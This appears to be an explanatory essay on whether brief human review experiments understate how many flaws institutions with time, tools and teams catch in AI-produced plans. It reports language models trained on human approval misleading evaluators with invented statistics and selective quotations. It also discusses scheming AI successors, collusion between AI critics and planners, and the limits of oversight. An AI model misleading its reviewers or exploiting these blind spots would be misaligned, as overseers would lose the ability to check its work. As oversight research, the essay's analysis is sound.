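# Whether short, single-session review experiments understate what institutions with tools and teams can catch

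## What short review experiments measure and what they leave out

Human oversight of AI systems depends heavily on review, in which a person reads the code, answer or plan a model has produced and decides whether to accept it. Researchers study how well people do this with short experiments. Each reviewer judges a piece of work in one sitting, under a time limit, and the researchers score the verdict against known answers. Reviewers miss a great deal under these conditions.

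How worrying this is depends on what the review is for. The hardest case is a superhuman planner, an AI system that produces better plans than any human could, which people may therefore be unable to check. If people must approve such plans before anyone carries them out, their approval is a safeguard only to the extent that they would reject bad ones. Do poor results in short experiments predict that they would approve bad plans?

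To settle such a matter, a sensible government or company would use institutional review rather than give the plan to one person for ten minutes. In institutional review, an organisation can spend days or weeks checking, use several people and tools, and return to the work later. Some conclude that real institutions would catch far more than the experiments suggest. Others reply that extra hours and reviewers bring quickly shrinking gains on the flaws that matter, because reviewers tend to miss the same things. The experiments may also overstate what institutions catch, if people check harder in a study than on an ordinary working day.

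*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) separates two causes of evaluator error. It classes mistakes made for lack of time, attention or care as a tractable problem, and people's inability to evaluate performance on difficult tasks well as a fundamental one. As evidence for the second, it cites evaluators who missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries despite having unlimited time. An institution can provide more time and attention, but it is much less clear whether it can provide the ability to judge work that is too hard for its staff. A miss in a short experiment looks the same whichever cause produced it.

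### The measures, with an example

Suppose a reviewer reads 100 plans, 20 of which contain one flaw each. She finds the flaw in 12 of the 20 and rejects those plans, but approves the other 8. She also reports flaws in 10 of the 80 sound plans.

The reviewer's detection rate, the share of the flaws present that she finds, is 12 out of 20, or 60%. Her 8 approvals of flawed plans are false approvals, a rate of 8 out of 20, or 40%. (Some AI papers call this the false positive rate, which can confuse readers used to medical testing, where a "positive" is a detected problem.) The 10 sound plans in which she reported a flaw are false alarms, a rate of 10 out of 80, or 12.5%. Her overall error rate of 18 plans in 100 can look respectable even though she approved two in five of the flawed plans.

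Researchers score reviewers against the list of the 20 flawed plans, which they treat as the ground truth however they established it. A mistake in that list causes an error in every rate above.

A subtle flaw is one that most competent reviewers miss in one unaided reading. A reviewer who catches 12 obvious flaws but misses 8 subtle ones has a detection rate of 60%, so the average is a poor measure of how well reviewers catch subtle flaws, the kind a superhuman planner would be most likely to leave behind.

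In the example, the detection rate and the false approval rate add up to 100%, but they don't have to. A reviewer who finds one of a plan's five flaws has a detection rate of 20% and still does not approve the plan. A reviewer who rejects a flawed plan for a mistaken reason avoids a false approval without detecting a flaw. The two experiments below differ on this point.

### Judging answers and programs against the clock

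*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, International Conference on Learning Representations, 2025) used two tasks to measure how often people under time pressure approve wrong work from a language model.

The first task was reading comprehension, using questions from QuALITY, a dataset built on passages that average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). For each question the researchers kept two options, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model picked an option and wrote an argument for it. An evaluator then saw the passage, the question, both options and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which option was right. The 35 evaluators came from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students.

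In the second task, 10 students judged whether a model's program solved a given problem. Most studied computer science or electronic engineering, and all were experienced Python programmers. They had ten minutes per program and could write their own test cases and run the code. The answer key for both tasks came from people who had worked without time limits.

The researchers took steps to improve the quality of the reviewing. They first hired 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programming task, gave each of them ten practice items, and dropped those who were careless, agreed blindly with the model or appeared to be cheating. Reviewers earned $3 for judging an answer correctly and $1.50 for judging it incorrectly. For a program, they earned up to $9 for a correct judgement and as little as $1 for an incorrect one. The researchers also disabled copying in the programming task so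 that nobody could paste the code into a chatbot.

Each evaluator judged outputs that a model produced before and after it was trained on human-style feedback, without knowing which version wrote each one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's judgements of a model's outputs and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. They then train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores more highly.

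Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the answering model. One used a reward model fitted to people's judgements of arguments about this kind of passage, and the other used a reward model fitted to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. They had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, to simulate a hurried human check.

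| Task and training signal | Error rate before training | Error rate after | False approval before | False approval after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Answers, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training barely improved the models' correctness, while human approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. Error rates rose for more than 70% of the people who evaluated answers and for 90% of the ten students who evaluated programs, though with so few students the result for programs is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

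Guessing at random between two options would be wrong half the time. Evaluators judging the starting model's answers did only modestly better than that, and they did worse than chance after the model was trained with the task-specific reward. The starting model was the same in both answer comparisons, but its false approval rate was 41.0% in one and 46.7% in the other. Differences of five or six points are probably noise or due to which questions were included. The rises of 18 to 24 points are well outside that range. To make the comparisons fair, Wen and colleagues computed false approval only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, which by their sampling scheme is roughly 100 questions per comparison.

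The scoring was lenient towards the evaluators in two ways. They gave their confidence on a five-step scale, and the researchers counted a verdict as approval only if that confidence was above 50%, so someone who chose "unsure" about a wrong program counted as not having approved it. Evaluators also did not have to locate the error to get credit for rejecting the work. The false approval rate for programs was 47.9%, which means the students did not approve 52.1% of the wrong ones, but an unknown part of that 52.1% reflects doubt or luck, so they actually detected errors in a smaller share.

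Evaluators had little time in both tasks, and very little for judging answers. Those judging answers used the full three minutes, both before and after training. A 5,000-token passage is about 3,700 words, which takes an adult about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. The evaluators cannot have read the passages in full, so they must have searched them or relied on the model's argument. These questions are hard to answer with a quick search. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) cites evidence that annotators with strong incentives could not reliably answer QuALITY questions with only 45 seconds' access to the passage.

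Evaluators spent an average of 540 of the 600 seconds allowed on each program from the model before training, and 558 seconds on each program from the model after it. Averages this close to the limit mean that few people stopped early by choice. For the programs from after training, the average shortfall was 42 seconds, so at most half of the reviews can have ended 84 seconds or more before the limit. Wen and colleagues use these figures to rule out laziness as the reason for the rising error rate, and they do that well enough. But the experiment cannot show what several more minutes or hours would have added, because no review could run past 600 seconds and the 18-second difference between conditions is far too small to test the effect of more time.

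### What the critique of the training removes

The jump after training is the contested part of the result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reviewed the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and concluded that major bugs in the training set-up may explain much of the jump.

Chandna and colleagues object mainly to the reading task. During training, the reward model saw the question, the two options and the model's argument, but never the story, so it could not reward a correct answer over a plausible one. The model in training saw only the opening of each story. Chandna and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o, to check whether these shortened stories still held the information needed to answer the question, and it found that about 86 to 88% did not. Training under these conditions can make a model's answers more convincing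 but can hardly teach it to answer correctly.

They then fixed one of the three training runs, the one with the general reward. They gave both models the full story, switched to a newer base model that could handle longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they restored the shortened stories while keeping the other changes, accuracy barely rose above chance, but the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The original effect therefore seems to have depended on a particular combination of an older model, particular prompts and missing text, which would be surprising if it were a general consequence of RLHF.

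Chandna and colleagues' case is weaker for programs. About 35% of the problem descriptions were cut off before the end during training, and the limit on output length may have led the model to write dense code that people find hard to read. They did not rerun that training with the faults corrected.

Wen and colleagues told their critics that the limited information was part of the design, since real human judges often lack the time to check a long text. Chandna and colleagues answer that the original paper mentions none of this and presents its training as standard practice. The critics have the stronger argument here, because the paper's main claim is that misleading behaviour emerges from ordinary training, and a training run in which almost nobody could have found the right answer is poor evidence for that. The critics do not dispute the broader worry that optimising for human approval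 creates an incentive to mislead people.

None of this changes what the evaluators did, because the software cut the stories for the model, while the evaluators had the passage in front of them. Chandna and colleagues neither repeated the human part of the study nor claimed to have refuted it. People with three or ten minutes approved 30% to 47% of the wrong outputs from models before the disputed training, and 48% to 70% of those from models after it. The lower range is safer to apply to other settings, but it still needs caution. The critics found that the released starting model for the reading task chose option B in 88.5% of cases. It performed poorly at reading, and the evaluators were often judging arguments from a model that could not determine the answer.

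The higher range is still useful because it shows how well people review work that some process has shaped to look right, whatever the reason. The arguments that fooled people after training contained invented statistics and selectively chosen quotations, and they were more consistent than the earlier ones. Whether a superhuman planner's output would resemble these arguments depends on how its developers trained it. In a smaller follow-up on 160 of the questions, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for matching the answer key, and false approval rose much less. That remedy requires an answer key, which may not exist for plans that no human can check.

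### Reviewing code with a missing check

The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study had only one try. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) gave reviewers a second try and no stated time limit, so it fits the definition of a short review experiment only loosely. It contains no AI-written code, but it compares two planted flaws with the same root cause, only one of which is well known.

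The 146 participants reviewed a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' holidays, and 105 of them reported at least three years of professional programming. They were volunteers from web forums, social media and the researchers' own networks. The researchers excluded anyone who skipped steps or admitted to not taking the task seriously. Participants knew that the study was about code review, but nobody told them at the start that it was about security.

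Each participant received one of two versions at random. In the version 80 people saw, the program inserted a user's text directly into a database command, so an attacker could type in their own commands. This flaw, called SQL injection, is a textbook example. In the version the other 66 saw, the program never checked that the number of holiday days an employee wanted to buy was positive, so an employee who entered a negative number would receive money. Both flaws are failures to check input, and the visible code was enough to find either.

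After the first review, the participants answered questions about their security knowledge. The researchers then told them that the code contained a vulnerability, without naming its type, and invited anyone who had not found it to look again.

| | SQL injection (80 people) | Missing quantity check (66 people) | All (146 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found in first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) | 66 (45%) |
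| Found only after the warning | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Never found | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) | 60 (41%) |

These are strict detection rates, since participants got credit only if they pointed out the planted flaw. By the definition above, the missing quantity check was a subtle flaw for this group, although understanding it takes no special expertise and fixing it takes one line.

The second look helped most where the flaw was familiar. Of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection, 13 found it after the warning, and many of them said they had needed a reminder to think about security. Of the 52 who had missed the quantity check, 7 found it. The warning also helped more than an ordinary second look would, because reviewers then knew for certain that something was wrong and roughly what kind of flaw it was, which reviewers at work rarely know. So 20 out of 80 is probably a generous estimate of what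 rereading adds, though the same person reread the code in the same session, without a night's sleep or a conversation with a colleague in between.

Braz and colleagues also planted an ordinary programming bug, mainly to check whether participants were paying attention. In the first review, 76 of the 146 found it. In the second, nobody did, because the warning had directed their attention to security problems and away from other bugs. In eight of the explanations for missing the quantity check, participants said they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability.

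After controlling for other factors, the length of the first review did not significantly predict whether a participant found the flaw. How often participants reviewed code and whether they habitually thought about vulnerabilities while programming were significant predictors. The result for review length is weak evidence about the effect of time, because participants chose how long to spend, and someone who is lost may take longer than someone who sees the problem at once. Still, it suggests that lack of time was not the main obstacle here. Participants attributed missing the quantity check to lack of attention, a focus on other aspects of the code, or lack of knowledge. An institution could address some of these with a checklist or a specialist. Braz and colleagues caution that developers may be more attentive when they review their own projects, where more is at stake.

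### The missing conditions

Each study withheld several of the conditions that an institution can provide, so the results alone cannot show which missing condition accounts for which misses. The students in Wen and colleagues' programming task could run the programs on inputs of their own choosing, and they still approved 29.6% of the wrong programs before the disputed training and 47.9% after it. Braz and colleagues' participants had a second look and no stated time limit. The usual summary, that reviewers in such experiments have no time, tools, colleagues or feedback, is therefore too sweeping. Reviewers in both studies did, however, lack a colleague to consult and a run of past verdicts with the correct answers attached.

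| Condition | Wen and colleagues, answers | Wen and colleagues, programs | Braz and colleagues, code change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 minutes, all of it used | 10 minutes, of which 540 to 558 seconds used on average | No stated limit |
| Tools | The passage on screen | Could write test cases and run the program | Browser viewer with old and new code side by side |
| Colleagues | None | None | None |
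| Feedback | Ten practice items beforehand; none reported during the main task | Ten practice items beforehand; none reported during the main task | The answer, after both reviews were over |
| Second look | None; each question seen once | None; each problem seen once | One, in the same session, after a warning that a vulnerability was present |

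## The case that these experiments understate what institutions catch

An organisation deciding whether to build a factory or approve a drug would normally ask for rival proposals, have specialists criticise them, run tests, and stop the work if early results looked bad. Optimists argue that organisations would treat a superhuman planner's output at least as carefully, so the miss rates in short review experiments come from a procedure that nobody would use when the stakes are high.

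### Drexler's open agency model

In 2023 Eric Drexler, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed a specific structure for this idea, which he called the open agency. People give a goal and a budget to several generative models, which propose a variety of plans. Diverse, independent evaluators compare and criticise the plans and help people choose one. Agents with narrow tasks then carry it out in small steps, while other independent systems monitor the results so that people can revise the plan. Drexler contrasts this with the "unitary agent" picture of advanced AI, in which a single system has its own goals, makes plans that may be secret, and carries them out while people try to control it from outside.

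Drexler would divide the work into roles, but he stresses that any role could go to an arbitrarily capable model, so the critics could be as capable as the planner. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later essay on his site, he says human institutions already handle ambitious projects this way. "No single person understands everything", he writes, yet spacecraft reach the Moon. People would still choose among the plans, with advice from AI systems that point out problems and clarify trade-offs.

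A reviewer in such an arrangement can compare rival plans, each with its own advocates and critics, whereas evaluators in Wen and colleagues' reading task saw an argument for only one of the two options. She can also be strict, because she has other plans to choose from. Drexler suggests that poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection, and an institution with ten proposals can reject the ones its reviewers cannot follow. It would lose some sound plans but approve fewer bad ones.

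Institutions can also find flaws after approval, because they keep monitoring once the work starts. A review experiment ends with the verdict, so it cannot measure what monitoring would add. Monitoring could help a lot with a flaw that causes trouble early, while people can still reverse the damage, but it does not help with a flaw that has no visible effect until the final step.

Drexler argues that adversarial roles, diverse training and limited communication would all work against collusion between the AI critics and the AI planner. The design is reasonable, but he offers no measurements of how often such critics find a planner's subtle flaws. His Moon example shows that institutions can complete projects that no one person fully understands, but the engineers involved were checking the work of people with roughly their own abilities.

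### Where human evaluation has worked

In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether people could judge AI-written research well enough to hand over much of the work of making AI systems safe. He offers a reason to trust human evaluation based on its record, which he calls "fairly strong" in sciences such as physics and biology, because these fields have made clear progress and their experts agree about a great deal.

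He attributes this success to scientists' ability to test ideas against experiments and refine them as new data arrive, and to check mathematics by formal methods, which people have done fairly well even without software. He thinks evaluation is weaker where these are missing. Neuroscientists, for example, have limited experimental access to the brain, and economists often cannot run controlled experiments.

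This helps the optimists' case, since a single session rules out experiments and repeated refinement. But long-run progress shows only that a field eventually corrects enough of its mistakes, not what share of flaws reviewers find before anyone acts on the work. If scientists take twenty years to overturn a false result, the field has made progress, but anyone who relied on the result in the first year suffered from a false approval.

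Carlsmith is much less confident about what he calls conceptual research, where evaluators have no experiment or formal check and can only think and argue. His examples include philosophy, futurism and some political debates, and he considers the human record there "pretty weak" because disagreements persist so long. Whether work counts as conceptual depends on the evidence available when someone has to judge it. A forecast counts because nobody can know the true answer at that time. He also includes overall strategies and safety cases, which are arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

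Many of a superhuman planner's proposals would probably fall into this class. Engineers could pilot a new chemical process before building the full plant, but a government could not carry out a twenty-year economic plan before deciding whether to approve it.

Carlsmith also doubts that more labour always helps. In his example, a giant team of average workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, would be poorly placed to evaluate new research in string theory, even with the work split into small parts and AI systems debating it for them. He adds that human string theorists might be just as poorly placed to evaluate superhuman work in their own field. His optimism concerns AI research at the level of top human experts, so it does not automatically extend to a superhuman planner.

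Institutions may also have less evidence of good intent when the work comes from an AI system. Carlsmith points out that people who evaluate a colleague's research usually have good evidence that the colleague was trying to do it well. This matters because checks that catch every innocent mistake in a program might still miss a bug that the programmer hid on purpose. Without comparable evidence about an AI system's intentions, an institution would have to inspect the work more thoroughly to be equally confident in it.

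### The argument in steps

Neither Drexler nor Carlsmith sets out to reinterpret review experiments, but their views fit into an argument that does:

1. Short review experiments take away time, colleagues, tools and feedback.
2. Each of these raises the detection rate.
3. Institutions have all four and combine them.
4. So the detection rates in the experiments are a floor, and an institution would find at least that share of the flaws.
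5. The real rate lies far above the floor.

The claims about what experiments remove, what each resource adds and what institutions do are all empirical. The two studies above showed that the first is only partly true. What each resource adds may depend on whether a flaw is obvious or subtle. And an institution that employs specialists may not assign them to the plan in question.

Treating the measured rates as a floor also assumes that people check about as carefully at work as they do in a study, and they may not.

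The weakest step in the argument is from treating the experimental detection rate as a minimum to concluding that the real rate is much higher. The earlier steps suggest that institutions catch more, but not how much more. Suppose reviewers in an experiment find 40% of the flaws and an institution finds 45%. The experiment understates what the institution catches, but the institution still misses more than half. We also can't add up the gains from each resource, because a colleague and a software test may find the same flaw. Optimists therefore need a separate reason to expect a large gain. Two fairly good candidates are the arithmetic of independent reviewers and the way researchers establish the correct answers in the experiments themselves.

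### What independent reviewers would find

Suppose each reviewer has probability *p* of finding a given flaw, and so probability 1 − *p* of missing it. Independent reviewers are people for whom one person's miss does not make another's more likely. If *n* of them check the work, the probability that all of them miss the flaw is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The probability that at least one finds it is therefore:

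1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With 100 flaws and *p* = 0.315, one reviewer finds about 32 and five together find about 85. The table gives the expected number for this and two lower values of *p*. The middle value, 0.212, is the rate at which Braz and colleagues' participants found the missing quantity check in their first review.

| Independent reviewers | Flaws found of 100, *p* = 0.05 | *p* = 0.212 | *p* = 0.315 |
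|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 21 | 32 |
| 2 | 10 | 38 | 53 |
| 5 | 23 | 70 | 85 |
| 10 | 40 | 91 | 98 |
| 20 | 64 | 99 | Over 99 |

In the optimistic case's most impressive example, a team of five would have a 70% chance of finding a flaw that about four in five individuals missed, even if nobody on the team had more time, better tools or any feedback.

The formula has some empirical support from software design. *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (Nielsen and Landauer, 1993) applied it to eleven studies in which test users or expert evaluators looked for features that made a system hard to use. The formula's curve mostly fitted the data very well, with an average *p* of about 0.31. *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users* (Nielsen, 2000) popularised the result as a rule that five people find about 85% of the problems.

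An institution can also choose better reviewers. Three groups in Nielsen and Landauer's data evaluated the same telephone banking system. On average, a non-specialist found 22% of the known problems, a usability specialist 41%, and someone who also specialised in that kind of interface 60%. The fitted values of *p*, which are slightly lower than these averages, imply that two people from the most expert group would find about 82%, roughly as many as seven non-specialists.

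Institutions can also test repeatedly, which a single-session experiment does not allow. Nielsen recommends three tests with five users each over one test with fifteen, because designers can fix problems between tests. He estimates that the first test misses 15% of the problems and that the second finds most of those, leaving about 2% of the original problems. He warns that the fixes may introduce new problems, but later tests can check for those too.

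How far this carries over to subtle flaws depends mainly on independence and *p*. Nielsen and Landauer think independence is a reasonable assumption when evaluators inspect an interface separately, but people who never confer can still miss the same things, in which case the formula overestimates what they will find together. *p* also varies widely, from 0.12 to 0.58 in the studies they analysed. *Why and when five test users aren't enough* criticises the five-user rule for assuming too much about individual differences in what people discover and for using optimistic values of *p*. If each reviewer has only a 5% chance of finding a flaw, an institution would need 45 independent reviewers for a 90% chance that at least one finds it.

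An institution may also fail to act on a flaw that one reviewer finds. The formula counts a success if anyone notices the problem, even if four colleagues disagree. An institution could reject every plan that draws an objection, but false alarms accumulate just as detections do. If each of five independent reviewers raises a false alarm on 12.5% of sound plans, 49% of sound plans will draw at least one objection. The institution then has to work out which objections are correct. Checking a specific objection is often easier than finding the flaw, and the extra time and tools would help, but the formula does not cover this stage.

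### How the experiments' answer keys were made

The second reason to expect a large gain is the way the experiments establish ground truth. The people who set the answers in Wen and colleagues' study had no time limits. Three to five of them settled each reading answer, and others wrote the tests for the programs, an average of 34 per problem. Wen and colleagues say that experts without time limits, often several together, typically establish true correctness. Optimists can fairly say that the researchers therefore have to assume that slower, collective work gets these items right, even though their experiment is supposed to cast doubt on that advantage.

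For the reading questions, the assumption has good support. In *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) ran the 45-second test mentioned earlier, with five people answering each four-option question. A majority of the five answered wrongly on 49.9% of the final questions. The researchers then gave a sample of 367 questions to new readers with no time limit, three per question. The new readers' majority vote matched the answer key on 93.5% of the sample, and on 89.1% of the harder questions, defined as those that the hurried majority had got wrong.

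Pang and colleagues estimate that the slow readers, who had no time limit, took 50 to 60 minutes to read one passage and answer 20 questions. That is about three minutes per question, the same as Wen and colleagues allowed. The difference is that the slow readers read the whole passage once and could use that understanding for all 20 questions. An institution can do the same if it has a standing team that already knows the background to each new plan. The comparison is imperfect, though, because nobody gave the slow readers a persuasive argument for the wrong answer.

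This is evidence that many misses in the reading task came from the conditions and not from any limit on what people can understand. But it comes from questions the researchers selected because people could settle them. Pang and colleagues kept the 88.4% of their writers' questions for which a majority agreed on one answer and considered the question clear. The 93.5% figure therefore leaves out cases where slow, collective judgement had already failed. It also measures whether one group of careful readers agrees with another, so a misreading shared by both groups would count as a correct answer.

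The reading questions were also unusually easy to settle because each writer had read the passage and knew which answer they intended, and the passage contained the information needed to check it. With a new plan, nobody knows at the start whether it will work, and much of the relevant information may not exist until someone carries it out. We therefore cannot infer from success on the reading questions how a slow, collective review would do on such a plan.

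Even where correct answers exist, people working slowly can produce a poor answer key. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, checked the tests in APPS, the collection of programming problems that Wen and colleagues used. They took 50 problems for which their own model had written a program that passed every test, examined one such program per problem by hand, and found that 60% were wrong. Their model had made 10,000 attempts at each problem, which gave wrong programs many chances to pass, so the share is probably lower in Wen and colleagues' study. But any wrong program that passed every test would have counted as correct there. A student who rightly rejected one would have earned less, and approving one would not have counted as a false approval.

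Li and colleagues largely solved this problem in their own collection by raising the average number of tests per problem from about 12 to 204 and removing problems whose tests were still inadequate. This cut the share of wrong programs among those that passed from 62% to 4%. An optimist could cite this as an example of what tools and effort can achieve, though the method depended on many human programmers having already solved the problems. To create the new tests, Li and colleagues altered existing inputs, ran 30 correct solutions on each altered input, and kept the input only if all 30 gave the same output. People checking a superhuman planner's proposal would not have 30 correct plans to compare it with.

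## The case that extra time and extra reviewers soon stop helping

Sceptics think that competent reviewers miss flaws for largely the same reasons, whereas the optimists' calculations rest on the assumptions that each reviewer has the same chance of finding every flaw and that misses are independent. If the sceptics are right, a second careful reading will miss largely the same flaws as the first, and an institution that adds hours and staff will mostly pay to find the same flaws again.

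In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute make a version of this argument about AI safety research. They examine a plan like the one Carlsmith discusses, in which AI agents take over more and more of the research on keeping their successors safe. People and agents would combine the results into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next system is not scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). They set aside the possibility that the agents sabotage the research and consider whether the assessment could still be badly wrong.

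Whether extra time and reviewers help depends on the kind of task. Some tasks, such as proving a theorem, are crisp, meaning that experts reliably agree on whether the result is correct. Others are fuzzy, meaning that they lack clear criteria. Fuzziness alone does little harm. For example, people reliably judge whether a picture shows a bus, even though it is hard to specify exactly what makes it show one. Problems arise on fuzzy tasks where human judgement is also "systematically flawed", such as deciding what experiments on a weaker AI system imply about a stronger one.

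The word "systematically" matters because averaging many judgements cancels most of the error only when judges err in random directions. If they all err in the same direction, the average will be wrong too, and adding judges only makes the institution more confident in the wrong answer.

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium through which light waves supposedly travelled. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it despite lacking evidence for it, and gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity of 1905. The aether was a shared blind spot, a flaw or kind of flaw that reviewers tend to miss together. Physicists had decades, many experts and open criticism, but for a long time these were not enough to correct the error.

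Bowkis and colleagues mention several ways an institution could try to improve its judges: selecting and training them, designing displays that direct them to the most important decisions in a piece of work, and using structured deliberation such as the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds. They consider these measures likely to be insufficient because human judgement is "fundamentally limited". This is the least supported part of their argument. The paper contains no experiment, so it gives a reason to expect a limit but no estimate of where it lies. They also accept that many of the errors current AI systems make in research are still relatively easy to catch.

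### Evidence that fails together

People can reach wrong conclusions from individually sound results if they combine them incorrectly. In another of the paper's examples, an AI agent writes ten papers, each providing evidence that its successor is not scheming. If all ten rest on the same assumption about how such agents work, they can all be wrong for the same reason, and anyone who counts them as independent evidence will be overconfident.

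This effect can be large. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a reader starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the successor is scheming, and that each paper's result is twice as likely if the successor is not scheming. Ten independent results multiply the odds in the successor's favour by 2^10, or 1,024, leaving about a 0.1% chance of scheming. Now suppose there is still a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case the papers are no evidence either way and the chance stays at 50%. The overall chance of scheming is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5%, fifty times higher. More papers resting on the same assumption cannot bring it below 5%.

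Some of these links are easy to spot, such as a technique that two papers share. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about links nobody has noticed. An institution could avoid much of the difficulty by relying on a few key papers, but if an AI agent chooses them, the assessment depends on that agent's judgement of what matters.

Approvals from several reviewers are also pieces of evidence, and they can fail together for the same reason.

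### When some flaws are much harder than others

Suppose a plan contains 100 flaws. Each reviewer has a 60% chance of finding each of 50 easy flaws, a 5% chance of finding each of 30 hard ones, and no chance of finding the other 20. One reviewer finds about 32 flaws, the same number as in the optimists' example, where every flaw had a 31.5% chance of being found. But larger teams find far fewer flaws than in that example.

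| Reviewers | Flaws found if all are equally hard | Flaws found in the mixture | Easy ones (of 50) | Hard ones (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 32 | 30 | 1 or 2 |
| 2 | 53 | 45 | 42 | 3 |
| 5 | 85 | 56 | 49 | 7 |
| 10 | 98 | 62 | 50 | 12 |
| 20 | Over 99 | 69 | 50 | 19 |

In both cases, each added hour or reviewer finds fewer new flaws than the one before, so evidence of diminishing returns does not by itself favour the sceptics. The two sides disagree about how soon the returns shrink and where they stop. The fifth reviewer adds about 7 flaws if all are equally hard to find and 2 in the mixture. In the mixture, the next fifteen reviewers together add only 13, and no number of reviewers finds more than 80.

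The reviewers in the mixture never confer, and for any particular flaw, one person's miss has no effect on another's. They still tend to miss the same flaws, because a flaw that one person has missed is more likely than average to be hard to find. Of the 68 or so flaws that the first reviewer misses, about 20 are easy, 28 are hard and 20 are impossible. A second reviewer finds only about 13 of them, or 20%.

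A single reviewer's detection rate cannot show which of the two cases an institution faces. It is only the average of her chances of finding the different flaws, and very different sets of chances have the same average. What two people miss also depends on how widely those chances vary. If *m* is the average chance and *V* is the variance (the average squared distance from *m*), then two reviewers who find the same flaws hard will both miss this share of them:

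(1 − *m*)² + *V*

When all flaws are equally hard, the variance *V* is zero and two reviewers both miss 0.685², or 46.9%, of them. In the mixture, *V* is 0.0815 and they both miss 55.1%. Because *V* is never negative, the optimists' formula gives the lowest possible miss rate for reviewers like these. The same holds for larger teams.

The error is most serious when everyone approves. Suppose half of all plans contain one flaw drawn at random from this mixture, the other half are sound, and nobody raises false alarms. If ten reviewers all approve a plan, someone who assumed that all flaws were equally hard to catch would put the chance that it is flawed at about 2%. The correct figure is about 28%, because ten reviewers together miss 38% of the flaws.

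AI-written work may contain a larger share of hard-to-find flaws than human work does. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human feedback leaves behind mainly the flaws that people overlook. Suppose such training removes 40 of the 50 easy flaws and nothing else. One reviewer now finds 7 or 8 of the remaining 60 flaws, and five find about 17. The plan has improved, but five reviewers still miss 43 flaws, compared with 44 before.

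AI systems may also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. In one of the paper's examples, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model it is testing that this is a test for scheming. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might not check for it, even though the mistake is easy to fix.

The mixture of easy and hard flaws does not affect the 70% chance that five people would find the missing quantity check in Braz and colleagues' study, because that figure came from the measured rate for that flaw alone. But it holds only if an institution picks the five at random from people like the study's volunteers. Suppose instead that finding the flaw depends entirely on a habit that everyone in a department either has or lacks, and that 21% of departments have it. A team from a single department then has a 21% chance of finding the flaw,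 regardless of the team's size.

### How nuclear engineers estimate dependence

Risk analysts in the nuclear industry have long had to quantify this problem, because many safety procedures rely on one person checking another's work. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, defined five levels of dependence between human actions, from zero to complete. They considered true independence between a worker and a checker "most unusual".

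The final edition of the handbook, from 1983, gives a formula for each of the five levels. Yang and Park (2026) reprint the formulas in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*. THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, is the handbook's method. Each formula uses *k*, the probability that a person fails at a task when no earlier event affects it, to calculate the probability that she fails given that the person before her failed. The table applies the formulas to two checkers who would each miss 10% of errors working alone.

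| Dependence | Chance that the second checker misses an error the first missed | With *k* = 10% | Both miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | 10% | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*) / 20 | 14.5% | 1.45% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*) / 7 | 22.9% | 2.3% |
| High | (1 + *k*) / 2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

Each formula is a weighted average of *k* and 1, the probability of failure when failure is certain. At moderate dependence, for example, the 1 gets a weight of one seventh. *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983), a companion to the handbook, allows analysts to use 5%, 15% and 50% for low, moderate and high dependence when *k* is 1% or less. These values are consistent with the formulas.

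Swain and Guttmann extend the method beyond two people by assuming, for simplicity, that each action depends only on the one immediately before it. At high dependence, each checker after the first then misses 55% of the errors that reach her. It takes five checkers in all to reduce the share that everyone misses to 0.9%, about what two independent checkers achieve. This is still more hopeful than the mixture above, because the share keeps falling with every added checker instead of reaching a floor.

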